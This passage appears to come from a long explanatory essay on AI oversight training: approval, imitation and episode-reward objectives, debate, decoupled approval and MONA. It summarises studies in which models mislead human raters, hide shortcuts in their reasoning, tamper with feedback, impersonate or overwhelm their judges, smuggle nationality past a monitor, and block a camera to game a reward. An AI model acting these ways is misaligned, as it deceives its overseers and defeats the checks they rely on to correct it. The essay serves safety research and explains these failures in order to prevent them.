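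Approval training raises the average of V + e and can't separate true value from error, so one persuasive falsehood is enough to make it favor C over B. C's true value is 0.5 lower than B's, but its error exceeds B's by more than 0.5.

Under the episode-reward objective, the model can also gain by influencing how H rates its later actions. Suppose the model first reports to H on what it has read and then answers the customer's question. A plain report earns 0.7. A report that assures H that everything has been checked twice earns slightly less because H finds it wordy, but H then doesn't look at clause 9.

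| Report | Reward for the report | Best answer afterwards | Reward for the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | B | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| Reassuring | 0.65 | C | 0.90 | 1.55 |

The approval objective scores the report only by the rating the report itself receives, so the model learns to write the plain report. H then checks clause 9, and B wins. The episode-reward objective favours the reassuring report followed by the falsehood.

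The imitation loss doesn't reward a more persuasive attempt, because H writes the target answer before the model makes its attempt and never rates the attempt. But H's answer may already be wrong because a copy of the model misled H. If H believes a copy's false claim that clause 9 freezes the price, H will answer C, and the next model will learn to give that answer.

On-policy distillation may be a partial exception. Because teachers tend to continue repetitive text, a student that can't fully copy its teacher could improve its total score by starting to repeat itself. Training usually ignores how each token affects later scores, which removes most of this incentive.

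### Models that mislead their raters

Researchers had predicted for years that training on human ratings would teach models to mislead people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed this under ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program.

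Training the models raised the judges' approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely raised correctness. The judges also became worse at spotting errors. In one version of the experiment on the passages, they accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence. In programming, they wrote faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tend to run.

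The rewards came from automatic stand-ins for human raters, so tricks that worked on the stand-ins also worked on people. The short time limits probably made the judges easier to mislead, and an amplified overseer should do better. But the judges' pay depended on their accuracy, and nobody had told the models to deceive them.

Language models are easy to mislead too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model to solve mathematics problems. A weaker model judged the solutions, and its verdicts served as the reward. The verdicts grew more favourable while the share of correct answers rose and then fell. The solver had learned to add comments that posed as the judge's own, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through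 training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

### Would a cleverer overseer be enough?

Amplification is supposed to provide an overseer that the model can't fool. There is a good argument that this would remove the incentive to manipulate. Let I_H be everything H knows when rating an answer, and suppose H rates it at its expected value given that information:

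R = E[ V | I_H ]

Let I_X be everything the model knows. If H knows all of it as well, then averaging over what H knows but the model doesn't gives

E[ R | I_X ] = E[ V | I_X ]

The model's best estimate of its rating is then also its best estimate of the answer's real quality. That estimate may still be wrong, but the model can aim for a high rating only by aiming for a good answer.

The amplified overseer seems to satisfy the condition, since it contains several copies of the model and a person. But the model has information that the overseer lacks about how it produced its answer. Christiano's example is a model that has to draw an original picture and instead copies an existing one with a few changes. The model only needs to look at one picture, but to be sure that the result is original, H has to compare it with every picture the model might have seen. At one comparison a second, checking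 ten million pictures would take almost four months.

H can be much cleverer than the model and still fail here. Asking another copy of the model may not help either, because that copy has no record of how the picture was drawn.

Imitation has the same problem if it relies on a discriminator. The team draws original pictures and the model draws disguised copies. To tell them apart, the discriminator has to recognise originality, which requires the same ten million comparisons. It is in a worse position than H, who could look inside the model for signs of copying. Developers can't let the discriminator do that, because it would immediately reveal which pictures came from the model.

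Log-likelihood training largely avoids this difficulty, for the same reason that it penalises messages hidden in photos.

### Explanations that help the rater

One way to close the gap is to let H see how the model reached its answer. This is easy if the model visibly consulted one painting while drawing, but much harder if the painting is stored in its weights. Christiano therefore suggests also training the model to explain its work, for example by pointing out similarities between its picture and the pictures it learned from. H can confirm each similarity with one comparison.

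A useful explanation may lower the rating. Suppose H gives an original picture 0.9, an undetected copy 0.9, and an admitted copy 0.2, and the developers add a bonus b for admitting to copying. To make admitting better than hiding, 0.2 + b must exceed 0.9. But an original also earns 0.9, so the model would then do best by copying and admitting it. No bonus gives the right result as long as H can't tell an undetected copy from an original.

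Developers could instead reward the two parts separately, using the bonus to train only the explanation and the rating to train only the picture. This removes the incentive to copy just to be able to admit it. But H still has to judge whether an explanation is complete, and can't easily reward the model for having nothing to admit.

Written reasoning, the text in which many models work through a problem before answering, is the nearest thing to such explanations today. A training run at Google shows how easily the two goals conflict. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

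Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and no production model came from it. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and cites this run as an example of why.

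*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. It matters whether the evaluators looked at the models' actions or at their own accounts of those actions, since Google's run moved the two in opposite directions.

### Checking harder as the candidates multiply

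A long search can find a weakness in even a very reliable team. In the comments on William_S's post about reinforcement learning in amplification, Wei Dai pointed out that if some answer exploits such a weakness, long training will eventually sample it, reward it and make it common. William_S agreed and added that imitation has the same problem. Imitation does have this problem when the team being imitated searches for its answers.

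William_S hoped the team could check more carefully as the number of candidates grows. If one candidate in ten is a persuasive error and the team misses 1% of those, each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an error that gets through. After 1,000 candidates, the chance that at least one error has got through is 63%, and it keeps rising. If the team instead checks each successive candidate more carefully, so that it misses only 1%/n² of the errors at the nth candidate, the chance that any error ever gets through stays below 0.2%, however long the search continues.

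The later checks would take an extremely large amount of work. The idea also assumes that for every bad answer, some finite amount of checking always exposes it. The copied picture meets this condition, but only after ten million comparisons. William_S also hoped that the team could reject anything doubtful, which would lose many good answers but let almost no bad ones through. He said both ideas still needed to be worked out.

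### Quantilisation

Wei Dai suggested using quantilisation to limit the search instead. A quantiliser ranks a distribution of ordinary answers by rating, keeps a fixed share from the top and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how common each was in the original distribution.

In the contract example, the ordinary answers are 60% A, 30% B and 10% C. The top 40% by rating are all the C and B answers, so the quantiliser gives C 25% of the time and B 75%.

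| Share kept | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 40% | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| 20% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At 40%, quantilisation produces more B than the KL penalty or the small searches did on the same numbers. But the developers have to choose the share without knowing which answers are the persuasive errors. If they chose 10%, they would get only C.

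In general, a quantiliser that keeps a share s makes no answer more than 1/s times as likely as it was. At 40%, a harmful answer that ordinarily appears once in a million attempts can appear at most once in 400,000. This protects well against rare errors but poorly against common ones like C. The same limit applies to brilliant answers, so those that were rare stay rare.

As with small searches, the limit weakens if the developers repeat the procedure on its own results. A second round at 40% would give 62.5% C, and a third would give only C.

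### Decoupled approval

Some manipulation affects every rating at once. A model might flatter H into a generous mood, or alter the software that records the scores. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose a remedy for this case. The model draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one of them, a, but H rates the other, k, and training uses only that rating:

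Ordinary approval: (recorded rating of a) × ∇log π(a | s)

Decoupled approval: (recorded rating of k) × ∇log π(k | s)

Suppose the model can either do its work or alter the scoring software to add 1 to the next rating. It currently alters the software 10% of the time.

| Action | H's rating | Ordinary approval records | Decoupled approval records, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the work | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
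| Alter the software | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Under ordinary approval, the software change inflates its own rating enough to come out highest. Under decoupled approval, it inflates the rating of whichever action H is considering, so both averages rise by 0.1 and the difference between them stays at 0.6. The extra 0.1 works like a baseline in REINFORCE and doesn't change the average update.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the agent's latest feedback, so the agent can change that feedback by pushing a block. The results below are for one task, and the approval methods shown use policy gradients, the family of algorithms that includes REINFORCE.

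| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Episode reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Episode reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Imitation, feedback out of the agent's reach | 8% | 14.0 |
| Episode reward, feedback out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain by tampering, so 6% is roughly the rate of accidental bumps. Decoupled approval matched that rate. A second version, using a different learning algorithm, cut tampering from 26% to 12%. The imitation result isn't a fair comparison, because that agent learned from feedback it couldn't tamper with. Imitation did considerably worse when its feedback passed through the blocks, which Uesato and colleagues attribute mainly to how they built the blocks.

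The detector shows that a fixed check can fail when an agent trains against it. It caught all the tampering by an agent that had trained without it, but one that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The proof behind decoupled approval assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action. Persuasion inside an answer violates this assumption, because H has to read C to rate it, and C's false account of clause 9 raises only C's rating. Decoupling the two actions leaves that error at 0.6. The method also needs an overseer who can judge the long-term value of an action. In the experiments, this overseer was a network that had already learned from the true rewards.

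### Asking the overseer before the influence

Decoupled approval is one version of the broader idea that the overseer should judge an action before the action can change the overseer's mind. Abram Demski made the general argument in 2018, and Byrnes (2026) restates it in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*.

An agent that maximises the output of a utility function has an incentive to edit the function so that it always returns a high number. The fix is to have the agent evaluate plans with its current function, which gives a low score to editing it. Similarly, an agent that maximises a person's ratings has an incentive to brainwash the person. The same fix applies if the agent evaluates plans by what the person thinks of them now, because people who have not been brainwashed generally dislike plans to brainwash them.

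Byrnes offers a human comparison. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and wants Hugh's approval. Alex could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. But when Alex considers this plan, he imagines that Hugh would be appalled by it.

Byrnes discusses two difficulties that Demski had raised. The first is that no person can judge the agent's plans, because it may consider billions or trillions of them, in terms that people can't read. The agent therefore needs a learned substitute for the person, and the substitute may be wrong. The second is that the substitute is limited to what the person knows. If the agent is working on advanced nanotechnology and considers an experiment that relies on concepts nobody has heard of, the present overseer has no opinion about it.

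Iterated amplification is meant to solve both problems by using trained models in place of H and a team that understands more than H does. Byrnes doesn't expect it to work, though he thinks the argument about the present overseer may hold without it. A commenter on his post adds that nothing would correct imagined approval if it drifted from what is actually good.

A plan that is itself a piece of text can also deceive H while H is judging it. If the plan is "tell the customer that clause 9 freezes the price", H may find the claim as convincing as C would. H would object only if the plan also mentioned that clause 9 covers spare parts and that nobody will check. Having the present H judge plans is therefore a good defence against plans to change H later, but H needs honest explanations to catch falsehoods that H would otherwise believe on first reading.

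### An opposing critic

Debate rewards a second model for supplying what the first one left out. In the contract example, a critic facing C can quote the line in clause 9 about spare parts, which H can confirm in a minute. A critic that shares the solver's weights may also narrow the information gap, because it may have memorised the painting the solver copied and is rewarded for pointing out the copying.

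The best evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues, whose solver had learned to impersonate its judge. They ran the same training again with a critic. One model played both roles:

1. As the solver, it wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem.
2. As the critic, it read the solution and argued against it, usually in no more than 100 words.
3. The weaker judge, which did not change during training, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right.
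4. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. With six votes for the solver, they got 0.75 and 0.25.

The experimenters used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a third version that trained on them directly.

| Reward from | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

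The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, accuracy fell as the solver learned to fool the judge. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer, and the solver stopped posing as the judge. Developers working on a task without known answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training at that point.

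The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. When it had no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. With a limit, it still used bold type and capitals and complained about ambiguities in the problem. Kenton and colleagues think that current models will hack the judge unless developers restrict them. Yet a limit of 150 words may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error.

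Training overrode the instructions. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because it was rewarded for winning. The experimenters also told some solvers to give wrong answers, but accuracy still recovered to about the usual peak.

In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why they can tolerate a dishonest critic. After training, developers keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The critic argues as hard as it can, like a lawyer, and they admit that this doesn't inspire confidence. But it may lie as long as the solver learns to write solutions that hold up.

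When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, the critic began to invent quotations. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the damage. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions worked less well than having no critic, because the solver learned to fool the judge even faster. This suggests that comparisons are a poor defence against manipulation.

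These results come from mathematics, where steps can usually be checked. Kenton and colleagues expect that on questions of value, a judge will have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely persuasive ones. They also mention a similar experiment by another group in which accuracy improved but the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

In *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020), Hubinger proposes combining debate with imitation. Two copies of the amplified overseer debate a question, and the model trains on both the debate reward and the difference between its answers and the overseer's. Gradually reducing the weight on the debate reward would return training to imitation, with HCH as its limit.

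Shah questioned whether the theory of debate still applies when people pass on the models' arguments. His example is a model that advises someone on rock-paper-scissors. If the person plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper, the model should recommend paper half the time instead of recommending all three moves equally. Hubinger was not very worried, because he wants the procedure to end in amplification, not debate.

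### Manipulation that a copy inherits

Imitation needs fewer of these defences, because it doesn't reward the trained model for persuading H of something false. Falsehoods can still spread from one round to the next, depending on how many replies H relies on and how many errors H catches.

Suppose a copy of the model gives a misleading reply once in 1,000 times. H consults four copies for each answer and catches half of the misleading replies, and any that H misses makes the whole answer misleading. H and the copies together then give a misleading answer about twice in 1,000 times, and so does the next model if it imitates them perfectly. After ten rounds, more than half of all answers are misleading. If H caught 80% instead, the rate would shrink each round, to about one in 9,000 after ten. With four copies, H has to catch more than three-quarters of the misleading replies for the rate to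 shrink.

This growth can happen without any reward for manipulation, and it doesn't favor the most persuasive errors. Approval training does favor them, because errors earn high ratings when H misses them.

H can only catch what is visible in the replies, but models can also pass on traits through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists containing only numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting points.

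In iterated amplification, the teacher contains copies of the student's predecessor, so teacher and student may well share a starting point. If an early model had a tendency to mislead H, its successors could inherit it even from answers that H had checked and found correct. A person's own writing shouldn't pass on such a tendency, but most of the training data comes from models.

Imitation appears to shape much of how current models behave. Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce chosen examples, rather than from stages such as reinforcement learning. The team did not expect this result and warns that it may not apply to other model families or later versions of Gemini.

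## Incentives that reach beyond the current step

What a model writes now can affect its later scores over three timescales. Within a single answer, the opening limits what can follow, so a model that begins "No, never" must then defend a price freeze. Across the steps of a task, an email to the supplier affects the reply the model must deal with next. Across training rounds, the model's replies to H's subquestions shape the team's answers, which become the targets for the next model.

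| Does training reward looking ahead? | Imitation | Approval | Episode reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one answer | Not when the model predicts recorded words; yes when a discriminator judges the whole answer | Yes | Yes |
| Across the steps of a task | No | Only as far as the rating anticipates what follows | Yes |
| Across training rounds | No, if training treats the team's answers as fixed | No, if training treats the rating team as fixed | No, if training treats the rating team as fixed |

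Looking ahead within an answer is mostly desirable. A model needs it to write a coherent paragraph, and the overseer sees the whole result before rating it. Looking ahead across steps lets reinforcement learning find good long plans, but it also created the incentive to write the reassuring report in the contract example. Looking ahead across rounds serves no purpose in iterated amplification and could break the procedure.

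### Why the targets have to stay fixed

The current model appears twice in the imitation loss, once as the learner and once as a member of the team:

L(X) = D( Amplify(H, X), X )

This loss can shrink because X becomes more like the team, or because the team becomes easier to copy. Ordinary training can reduce the loss only in the first way, because it holds the team's recorded answers fixed while it adjusts X.

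Suppose H puts every question to two copies of X and can recognise a right answer. If each copy is independently right with probability x, the team is right with probability 1 − (1 − x)². Suppose also that X is right 30% of the time and that its loss depends on the gap between its accuracy and the team's.

| Model's accuracy | Team's accuracy | Gap if the target stays at 51% | Gap if the target moves with the model |
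|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 31 points | 16 points |
| 30% | 51% | 21 points | 21 points |
| 40% | 64% | 11 points | 24 points |

When the target is fixed, the model closes the gap by improving, but if it were also rewarded for changing the target, it would do so by getting worse, because a team with worse helpers is easier to match. Training would then push any model that started below 50% down to zero, where the team never finds the right answer and the model copies the team perfectly.

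The same danger exists for ratings. Replies that made H slightly more lenient would raise the next model's scores, so a model that received credit for those scores would have an incentive to influence H's opinions over many rounds. Someone rating a single answer would see little wrong with it.

### How selection can reveal a hidden incentive

Holding the targets fixed stops the learning rule from responding to the incentive to move them, but doesn't remove the incentive. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied how easily this protection can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learner changes the data it will later receive. For example, a news recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by getting better at prediction or by changing its audience into one whose clicks are easier to predict.

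In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience, and revealed otherwise.

In one of two very simple tests, a learner predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other will always be exactly zero at the next step. This makes its current predictions slightly less accurate but the next prediction easier.

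The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Reward now | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did at the previous step, defecting raises its current reward by half a point and lowers its next reward by a full point. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should therefore always defect, which counts as passing this test.

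Ordinary short-sighted learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed. The loss and the reward had not changed, but learners that happened to invest in the future did better later, so population-based training copied them.

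Some agents cooperated even when this selection took place after every step, which leaves no time for an investment to pay off. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperators because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, and so is already receiving the benefit.

The same correlation distorted the value estimates that Q-learning makes for each action, even with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. If both histories were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, but an agent that usually repeats its last action mostly gets −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

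This matters for amplification because developers usually train a model several times with different settings, abandon some runs and keep the best. If they chose the run whose final model matched its team most closely, they would favour the model that made its team useless. They would surely notice a failure that extreme, but they might not notice if answers became slightly easier to copy or H became slightly more generous. It would be safer to compare the runs on questions whose answers none of the models had influenced.

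Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. It brought cooperation close to its normal level in the simple tests, although agents in small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time when selection was frequent. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy but also changed users' interests faster and further.

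### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed and tested a version of the approval objective for multi-step tasks. Myopic training credits an action only with its immediate reward, so in this method any concern for the future has to come from the overseer's rating.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a in situation sᵢ that maximises

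r(sᵢ, a) + E[ γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … ]

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Myopic optimisation sets γ to zero and maximises only

r(sᵢ, a)

MONA adds the overseer's approval:

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In practice, the overseer can give one rating that covers both.

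In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish the foresight an overseer puts into the reward from the foresight that optimisation adds by counting later rewards. An agent that relies on the overseer's foresight can still surprise the overseer with an idea, as long as it can explain why the idea would work.

In the contract example, a plain report to H earned 0.70 and a reassuring one earned 0.65. But the reassuring report stopped H from checking clause 9, so a persuasive falsehood earned more at the next step. Suppose H, when rating the report, expects the next answer to be worth 0.80 after either report.

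| Report | Its own reward | H's forecast | MONA's total | What the next answer really earns | Ordinary total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| Reassuring | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.45 | 0.90 | 1.55 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the reassuring report, while MONA favours the plain one. MONA does so because H saw no reason why reassurance would lead to a better answer, whether or not H recognised the trick.

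Farquhar and colleagues call this a multi-step reward hack, a strategy that earns a high return in an undesired way and needs at least two steps. MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, such as a falsehood that H believes on first reading. Farquhar and colleagues think preventing multi-step hacks is still progress, because a single action gives the agent fewer ways to undermine its evaluation and usually has less effect on the world.

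### What the theorem establishes

The formal version of the argument uses a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow from each quantity to the quantities it directly affects. The proof relies on an earlier result that an agent has an incentive to control a quantity if and only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that quantity, to a reward that counts towards the decision.

Theorem 3.1 applies this to an agent choosing action aᵢ, where sᵢ is the state that the action immediately affects:

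- A MONA agent has an incentive to control sᵢ, rᴵᵢ and rᴬᵢ, but not the later states sᵢ₊₁, … , s_T or the later rewards rᵢ₊₁, … , r_T.
- An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from step i to the end.

The proof is short. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a path runs from aᵢ through sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁ and so on to each later reward, and all of those rewards count towards aᵢ. Under MONA, only rᴵᵢ and rᴬᵢ count towards aᵢ. No path runs from the later states to either of these rewards, so the agent gains nothing by controlling those states.

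The agent can still gain by influencing rᴬᵢ, for example by persuading H that a bad action will turn out well. The result also assumes that no arrow runs from later states to the present approval. If H waits to see what happens before rating the action, that arrow exists and the theorem does not apply.

The theorem also doesn't establish what an agent will do. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a short-sighted agent could take the first step of a hack by accident, because that step also looked good at the time, and then easily find the rest. They think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks, but because of this possibility they can't prove that MONA rules out any hack.

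### Three experiments

In all three experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same rewards. The only difference was whether rewards from later steps counted towards earlier actions.

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The program's reward depended on how many of those tests it passed. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, the experimenters told it to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve during training.

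Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but very easy tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. This model earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests, where the MONA model did better despite earning lower rewards. These results held across ten runs of each method with different random seeds. Both models tried the easy tests during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced them for the rewards they brought later.

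In the second experiment, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewrite. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the rewrite. The experimenters invented the applications so that nationality predicted the right decision 100% of the time and cash flow 70% of the time. A score well above 70% would therefore suggest that the model was using nationality.

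With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's score rose well above that level, while the monitor penalised almost nothing. When the experimenters changed the nationality on an application but kept everything else the same, including the right decision, the score fell sharply. Information about nationality was therefore reaching the second step in a form the monitor did not detect. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its score. The experimenters ran each method five times.

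The monitor's penalty may not have taught the model to hide the information. In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the result hardly changed. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. Avoiding penalties on a model's reasoning may therefore not be enough to keep that reasoning visible.

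The third experiment uses a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The task is supposed to end after one box goes in, but it ends only if the camera sees this happen. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both into the hole.

This world is simple enough to calculate the best strategy for any planning horizon, meaning the number of future steps whose rewards count. With a horizon of one step and approval that reflected the intended behaviour, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the experimenters added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors some horizons gave good performance without hacking. In another test, training with MONA removed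 the hack from an agent that had already learned it.

These experiments are good evidence that the way training assigns credit can cause hacking, because nothing else differed between the two methods. They are weaker evidence about how often hacking occurs, because the experimenters designed the tasks to make it possible and the language model tasks had only two steps. The results also show that rating each step isn't enough for safety, since the ordinary agents were rated at each step too but could accept a lower rating now to get a higher one later.

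Developers also have to decide how large to make each step. A single click is easy to judge but reveals little about where the agent is heading, while a step that contains a week's work could hide an entire hack. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step too small for the agent to do anything unacceptably dangerous within it, but nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman agent.

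### Where the approval comes from

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more accurate kind of approval. They gave the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model being trained, which made the loan decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the rewrite. This replaced asking a language model whether the rewrite looked good. Because the copy was not updated during training, the model being trained could not coordinate its rewrites with its own later decisions.

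Hacking returned anyway, as the model learned to write applications that led the frozen copy to use nationality, though the experimenters had not intended this. Approval now depended on later events, so the model had an incentive to control them. The same would happen in the contract example if H let a copy write the next answer before rating the report. H would see that answer score 0.90 and would rate the reassuring report higher.

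Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself, and approves of actions that would help it do so. This is very safe, but the agent gains nothing from plans that the overseer couldn't carry out.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. The agent can then use plans that the overseer understands but couldn't have produced. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in their main experiments.
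3. The overseer asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team. Traders might notice that a rewritten loan application reveals nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and never mention that the reward would come from a hack.
4. The overseer finishes the task itself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward it gets. This excludes hacks that the overseer would almost never complete, but the agent may be able to nudge the overseer into completing one unknowingly.
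5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator. This is close to ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the agent can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer calculates the same credit that ordinary reinforcement learning would. MONA then has no benefit.

An amplified overseer seems to fall between the second and third. H rates the action without seeing its consequences, but relies on forecasts from copies of the model, which may know more than H does. If a copy predicts that a reassuring report will lead to a highly rated answer, H also has to ask why. If the copies report only the predicted rating and not the reasons for it, the problem with the prediction market recurs.

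Giving the overseer some information about consequences is probably harmless. In the comments on the blog post, Shah recommends letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, which should prevent many silly mistakes. The overseer still can't see how the rest of the plan turns out.

### An overseer that has to learn

The camera experiment used approval calculated from the right behaviour, which no real overseer could supply. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this calculation with a learned overseer. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour and how likely it was to lead to hacking. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

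| | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original experimenters released, and the last comes from Heath's pilot. The learned overseer's zero is weak evidence that it prevents hacking, because its agent trained for only 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiments, and usually failed to do anything useful. An agent that can't push one box into a hole is unlikely to manage the hack, which requires blocking a camera and pushing in two. Heath makes the same point, and adds that most of the results come from a single run. With longer training, the agent could learn to do the task without hacking, or the hacking could return.

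### Ngo's case against myopic training

Some researchers doubt that myopic training is worthwhile. Farquhar and colleagues link their remaining worries to Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), whose argument has four main parts.

Ngo first points out, as Leike and colleagues had, that the overseer has to know in advance which actions are good. An overseer of AlphaGo would have had to understand the advantages of each move instead of checking who won.

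Shah replied that somebody has to make such predictions for long-term plans anyway, because nobody can wait a hundred years to reward an action. If an amplified overseer predicts better than the agent, the agent can become superhuman without having to surpass its overseer. This answers the objection only if amplification works, and the loss of capability could still be large.

Shah also suggested letting the overseer watch the whole task before rating each action. Ngo answered that this would give up the safety benefit, because if a series of actions misled the overseer into admiring the result, the overseer would approve of every action in the series. The later loan experiment with the frozen copy supports Ngo's argument.

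Next comes a mathematical equivalence. The best possible long-term value of an action, Q, satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the next action a′. Given any approval function M, one can put M in place of Q and rearrange:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

An ordinary agent trained on this reward has the same ideal behaviour as a myopic agent trained on M. In the earlier example of two emails to the supplier, suppose H gives the firm email an approval of 1.1 and the modest one 1.5, and the best next actions after them would get 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. With γ = 1, the equivalent rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, the same as in the original example. Ngo concludes that myopic training can't be inherently safer, because any dangerous planning that helps an agent earn one signal also helps it earn the other.

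Nobody in the discussion disputed the algebra. Shah replied that small errors in a reward for long tasks can make a catastrophe worthwhile, because gaining power or resources helps with almost any such reward. The same is unlikely with small errors in approval, since the overseer would have to approve of the steps towards the catastrophe. Another commenter noted that every behaviour, even a random one, is ideal for some reward function. The existence of an equivalent reward is therefore weak evidence about the rewards people would actually write.

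The equivalence is also compatible with MONA's results. Ngo changes the reward along with the credit assignment, which keeps the ideal behaviour the same, whereas Farquhar and colleagues changed only the credit assignment, so the behaviour changed. Developers who already have an imperfect reward are in the same situation as Farquhar and colleagues.

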